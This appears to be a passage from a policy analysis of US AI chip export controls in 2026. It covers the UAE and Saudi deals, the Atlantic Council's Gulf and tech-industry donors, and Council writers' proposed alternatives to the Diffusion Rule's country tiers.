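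The conditions are tighter than that description suggests. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), advanced chips going to the UAE need a license unless the buyer and all the users are on an approved list. The list consists of the Emirati government, G42, its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. The government's approval doesn't cover state-owned companies. G42 and Core42 will lose their approval on April 6, 2027, unless BIS decides otherwise. BIS expects them to become American companies by then or apply again. BIS set no maximum number of chips within those limits.

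This deal fell well short of Kempe's bargain. Just Security found no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on relations with China or Russia. It also warned that removing the licenses would remove their conditions, which had been the main way to keep Chinese companies from renting the UAE's chips over the internet. The remote-access rule that BIS issued in November 2026 should close much of that gap, since it applies to data centers in every country.

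Saudi Arabia didn't get the same upgrade. Hancock (2026) reports in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* that Humain and Nvidia announced a plan in October to install around 27,000 chips, with up to 84 megawatts of capacity. Work was due to start by the end of 2026, with large deployments from mid-2027. The 27,000 chips are fewer than Commerce had authorized for Humain eleven months earlier, and less than 5% of the 600,000 Humain had talked about. *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (The National, 2026) reports that an unnamed American customer will get 50 of the 84 megawatts.

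Further approvals could become harder to get. Hancock says Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's chief executive in November gave members of Congress a new chance to push for chip-control bills. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told her that the existing deals were safe because they rest on agreements between governments, but that the Gulf had lost the deals' main driver.

### The Council's donors

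Some of the governments and companies in these deals give money to the Atlantic Council, which publishes a list of its donors by size of gift. Its *2025 honor roll of contributors* (2026) covers cash received in the year Kempe and Pelayo wrote.

| Cash given in 2025 | Gulf governments and state companies | Chip designers and large data center operators |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million or more | Embassy of the UAE | None listed |
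| $500,000–$999,999 | None listed | Amazon Web Services |
| $250,000–$499,999 | Abu Dhabi National Oil Company, Emirates Nuclear Energy Company | Google |
| $100,000–$249,999 | Aramco | Amazon.com, Meta, Microsoft, Qualcomm |
| $50,000–$99,999 | Embassies of Saudi Arabia and Kuwait | Nvidia |

The US Departments of State and Defense also gave at least $1 million each. The Council doesn't say which programs or articles the gifts on this list supported, so readers can't tell from the list whether any of them affected what Kempe or Pelayo wrote.

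Emirati support for the Atlantic Council predates the Diffusion Rule. The Council's *2023 Honor roll of contributors* (2024) lists the UAE's embassy and Meta in the top band of donors, and Abu Dhabi's oil company and Google in the band below. Neither G42 nor Humain appears by name among the donors for 2025, though some donors are anonymous. Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, has since acquired 49% of Humain, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026).

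## What did they want in its place?

Between April and June 2026, Atlantic Council writers published several plans for sharing AI technology with America's partners. None would cap how many chips a country can buy. The writers mostly want Washington to work more closely with its partners, though one group would also sort countries into tiers again.

### Calcara would start with older chips

Calcara wants the EU and the United States to cooperate first where it is easiest. His main example is legacy chips, the older chips used in products like cars and appliances. Both sides have companies that make these chips and customers that need them. He wants joint measures to stop China from flooding the world market and driving out other manufacturers. He thinks this could help convince the Trump administration that the EU is more than a "useful export destination".

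It might not help much with AI chips. Europe and the United States both make legacy chips and face the same competitor, but Europe is mainly a customer for AI chips, and the argument is about what the seller can demand.

His proposals on AI itself are modest. Officials would talk regularly so that neither side surprises the other, and they would consult companies more about what the technology can do. They would also assess AI security risks together and plan for how other countries might retaliate against new controls. Planning for retaliation is probably the most useful of these proposals, given how China's rare earth limits hurt European buyers in 2025.

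Calcara's most concrete idea is a small, informal EU-US group on AI export controls. It would share information, watch for chip diversion and align enforcement in specific sectors. If this group had existed in January 2025, the European Commission might have learned why 17 member states were in Tier 2, but the group would have had no power to change the list.

Calcara considers a grand agreement on AI unfeasible for now. US policy on China is too unpredictable, partly because American officials disagree about China and partly because they use export controls for several purposes, including trade bargaining. The EU doesn't have a common position on China either. Export controls involve security, which remains the responsibility of member states, and some governments have said that the Commission "has no role to play" in them. Calcara also doubts that the Trade and Technology Council, where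 Biden's officials discussed AI security with the EU, will return in its old form.

The two sides have worked together better on Russia. After the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, they agreed on a common list of restricted goods, including microelectronics, and aligned their sanctions on companies. But they saw the same threat in Russia, and Calcara himself says Washington is far more willing than Brussels to treat China as one.

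In the long run he would like a "club" of democracies, which might include Taiwan, Japan and South Korea. Its members would build a common market, share the burden of security policy and avoid unilateral bargaining tools. He advises Europe to develop "choke points" in the meantime, meaning technologies that others can't do without, because he doesn't expect Washington to accommodate Europe out of goodwill. Europe already has ASML's lithography machines and IMEC, a Belgian chip research center. But these give Europe leverage only if it might withhold them, and the club is supposed to end that kind of bargaining.

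### A commission with Nvidia on it

The GeoTech Center ran a larger project, the Atlantic Council Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which published its final report in June 2026. Thirteen of the 18 commissioners worked for technology companies. Nvidia and AMD, which design chips that BIS controls, each had a seat. Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Meta and Anthropic, which all need large amounts of computing power, each had one too. Kempe was also a commissioner. The co-chairs were Ron Ash, who runs Accenture's federal services business, and Kemba Walden, a member of the Council's board. Two senators and two representatives, evenly split between the parties, were honorary co-chairs.

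At least six commissioners handled public policy, government relations or external affairs for their companies, judging by their job titles in the launch announcement (Atlantic Council, 2025). No foreign government had a seat, including those of Tier 2 countries. The closest to a European member was the head of government affairs at Siemens's American subsidiary. Council experts and contributors wrote the chapters, and the Council asks readers not to attribute the findings to any individual commissioner or institution. Still, chip companies had an obvious interest in easier exports.

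The Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026) names the Diffusion Rule only once, in a closing chapter by Graham Brookie, Matt Petit and Ryan Pan. They group it with Trump's AI Action Plan, his AI export program and Pax Silica, the US-led coalition on AI supply chains, and see "some degree of continuity" between the two administrations. Both shared the broad aim of getting other countries to use American AI instead of Chinese AI, but Trump's officials dropped Biden's policy on how many chips Poland or India could buy.

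Brookie, Petit and Pan would still rank countries. They want the United States to distinguish between core allies and partners, emerging partners, unaligned or neutral countries, and adversaries. A country could move up, for example from emerging partner to core ally, by meeting clear standards. They warn against "excluding existing allies or significant economic partners". These changes would address much of Poland's complaint about Tier 2. However, Brookie, Petit and Pan don't say what the standards would be or what a country would gain by moving up.

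Other chapters discuss export controls without mentioning the rule. Sara Ann Brackett, who wrote about supply chains, thinks controls have slowed China's AI ambitions but not crippled them. She wants Washington to calibrate controls to constrain adversaries without alienating allies or making American companies unviable. Most people on either side of the Diffusion Rule debate could accept that goal, but she doesn't say how to choose between these aims when they conflict.

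Joseph Webster and Frank Willey argue that if chip sales to adversaries push up prices, American cloud companies will have less money for data centers and the power plants that supply them. They cite a 2024 estimate by researchers at the research group Epoch AI that AI chips make up roughly 44% of hardware and energy costs. DeBlanc-Knowles, one of the report's editors, had also warned in a December 2025 article that selling high-end chips to Chinese companies could erode America's lead in total computing power, according to the Atlantic Council's summary.

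The price argument also applies to sales to friendly countries. A chip sold to Riyadh is as unavailable to a data center in Virginia as one sold to Shanghai. Webster and Willey avoid this problem by saying that American and allied data centers both need rapid access to chips. If there aren't enough chips for all of them, some will have to wait, and without quotas, who waits will mostly depend on who pays more and whom Nvidia chooses to supply first.

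### A stack that allies help build

The Commission's most developed alternative is in *Allies and partners*, a chapter by Mark Scott, of the Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), and Ryan Pan (2026). They argue that selling allies a purely American AI stack won't work well for transatlantic cooperation. Other countries reasonably fear becoming dependent, they write, and some worry that Washington could use a "kill switch" to shut down their AI systems in a diplomatic dispute.

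They propose a global AI export framework to encourage investment in a range of advanced models and applications among the United States and its partners. These products would have to meet safety and security standards that the partners write together and promote in international standards bodies. "Provable technical controls" would back up the standards by letting partners verify security. The stack would include allied products, starting with energy equipment and chip manufacturing. Scott and Pan think allies could help most where the United States is weak, such as in chip fabrication, high-bandwidth memory, open-source models and critical minerals.

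Scott and Pan's standards apply to the products being sold, whereas the Diffusion Rule's security conditions applied to the buyer, because BIS worried about what would happen to chips after delivery. A model can pass every safety test and still run on chips that a dishonest data center operator rents to a forbidden customer. Scott and Pan also propose shared security baselines, including access controls and audits, but they don't make them a condition for buying chips.

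Brackett had already argued for judging security directly. The Council's summary of *Cloudbusting*, her December 2025 brief on trust in computing infrastructure, calls for a global cloud built on "technical assurances—not geography". That would be an alternative to tiers, since a secure data center in Warsaw would count as much as one in Frankfurt. But in the Commission's report, Brackett says there is still no meaningful consensus on how to evaluate trusted infrastructure.

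### Ray on Pax Silica and the export program

Trisha Ray also wants common standards. Her April 2026 Atlantic Council article, *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*, describes the Diffusion Rule as the culmination of years of American efforts to protect AI technology. Pax Silica is more transactional, and its members seem to have been chosen for what they can contribute, such as South Korea's chip manufacturing, Australia's minerals, and the energy and money of the UAE and Qatar.

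India, Singapore and the UAE are members, though the Diffusion Rule had put them in Tier 2. Ray says they objected to the idea that they had to stay at least a generation behind the frontier. That idea fairly describes the rule's limits on training the most advanced models, but the caps would have let them buy limited amounts of the newest chips.

Ray sets three conditions for Pax Silica's success. Two, local processing of minerals and freer movement of skilled workers, have little to do with who gets AI chips. The third concerns standards. Pax Silica offers members a "concierge" service for buying American AI, but products still have to meet each country's regulations. Ray suggests the coalition could become "a de facto global AI regulatory zone". This would remove barriers on the buyer's side rather than the seller's, where the Diffusion Rule applied.

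Ray criticizes the American AI Exports Program, through which the Commerce Department promotes packages covering the full AI stack. Some companies had asked Commerce to let trusted foreign suppliers join the groups that assemble these packages, but as of April, she writes, foreign companies appeared to be ineligible. In February, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had announced a National Champions Initiative to integrate partner countries' companies with the American stack, but Commerce's March guidance didn't mention it. Kratsios also announced new financing, partly through the World Bank and the Export-Import Bank, and a technology corps within the Peace Corps. Scott and Pan welcomed the corps, but they too thought the emphasis was still on American products and that partners remained skeptical of US intentions.

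### Who is refused, and who checks?

| Plan or policy | Who sets the conditions | What access depends on | Limits on quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule | Washington | Country, company headquarters and, for validated companies, security vetting | Country caps and percentage limits |
| Calcara's club | The members together | Membership | None proposed |
| Scott and Pan's export framework | The US, allies and partners | Partnership with the US, and products that meet shared standards | None proposed |
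| Brookie, Petit and Pan's country groups | The US, after seeking consensus | A country's group, with standards for moving up | None proposed |
| Pax Silica with Ray's standards | The coalition, under US leadership | Membership, based largely on capabilities | None proposed |
| US policy in late 2026 | Washington | Country, company headquarters and the data center's customers | No country caps |

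Suppose a Malaysian cloud company wants 30,000 H100s. Under the Diffusion Rule, BIS would have presumed approval as long as the order fit within Malaysia's cap. Since November 2026, the exporter has needed a license, but there is no cap. The outcome under the Council writers' plans is much harder to predict. Brookie, Petit and Pan might call Malaysia an emerging partner or a neutral country, and they don't say what either group could buy. The UAE would be just as hard to classify, since they describe it as carefully balancing its trade ties with Washington and Beijing.

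Scott and Pan don't say whether a Malaysian company with excellent security could overcome its country's record on diversion, or which technical controls they have in mind. One candidate is location verification, in which a chip reports where it is. Calcara notes that supporters think it might help stop smuggling, while opponents fear it would push other countries away from American technology. It could reveal that a chip had moved from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen, but not that a company in Shenzhen was renting a chip still in Kuala Lumpur. Somebody would have to check the data center's customer records for that, and none of the plans specifies which government or auditor would do it.

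Checks run by an American agency could also worsen the fear of a kill switch. Scott and Pan want Washington to give partners better assurances that their AI services will continue during a crisis. But in the same month as their chapter, Washington ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals, which gave partners good reason to want a say in who controls the checks.

Joint control can also deadlock. Calcara points to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports with both civilian and military uses. Russia is a member, and the group has been unable to make decisions since the invasion of Ukraine. A smaller group might avoid that deadlock, but its members would still need a way to settle disagreements over whom to refuse. Ray would probably want more than self-policing by companies. In October 2026 she argued that a new AI accord based on industry self-regulation would need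 binding enforcement or federal oversight, according to DFRLab's *Trisha Ray* page.

### Washington still sets the terms

Like the Council writers' plans, US policy in late 2026 has no country caps, but in most other ways it is closer to the Diffusion Rule. Washington wrote the November rule itself, and nationality still matters. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, a Malaysian company with excellent security doesn't qualify for the exemption that American-headquartered companies get. BIS has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion, which is the sort of unilateral pressure that Calcara's club would avoid.

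The remote-access controls fit the plans better. They depend on who uses the chips, so they address a risk that country tiers handle poorly.

BIS upgraded the UAE in July 2026, which resembles the advancement that Brookie, Petit and Pan want. But BIS based the upgrade on military support and investment promises, not on a published standard that Malaysia or India could also try to meet.

All these plans predate the November rule. Council experts commented that month on Jensen Huang's exit from Nvidia, but the summary on DFRLab's site describes a discussion of alleged espionage, markets and relations with Beijing, not of how partner countries should get chips.
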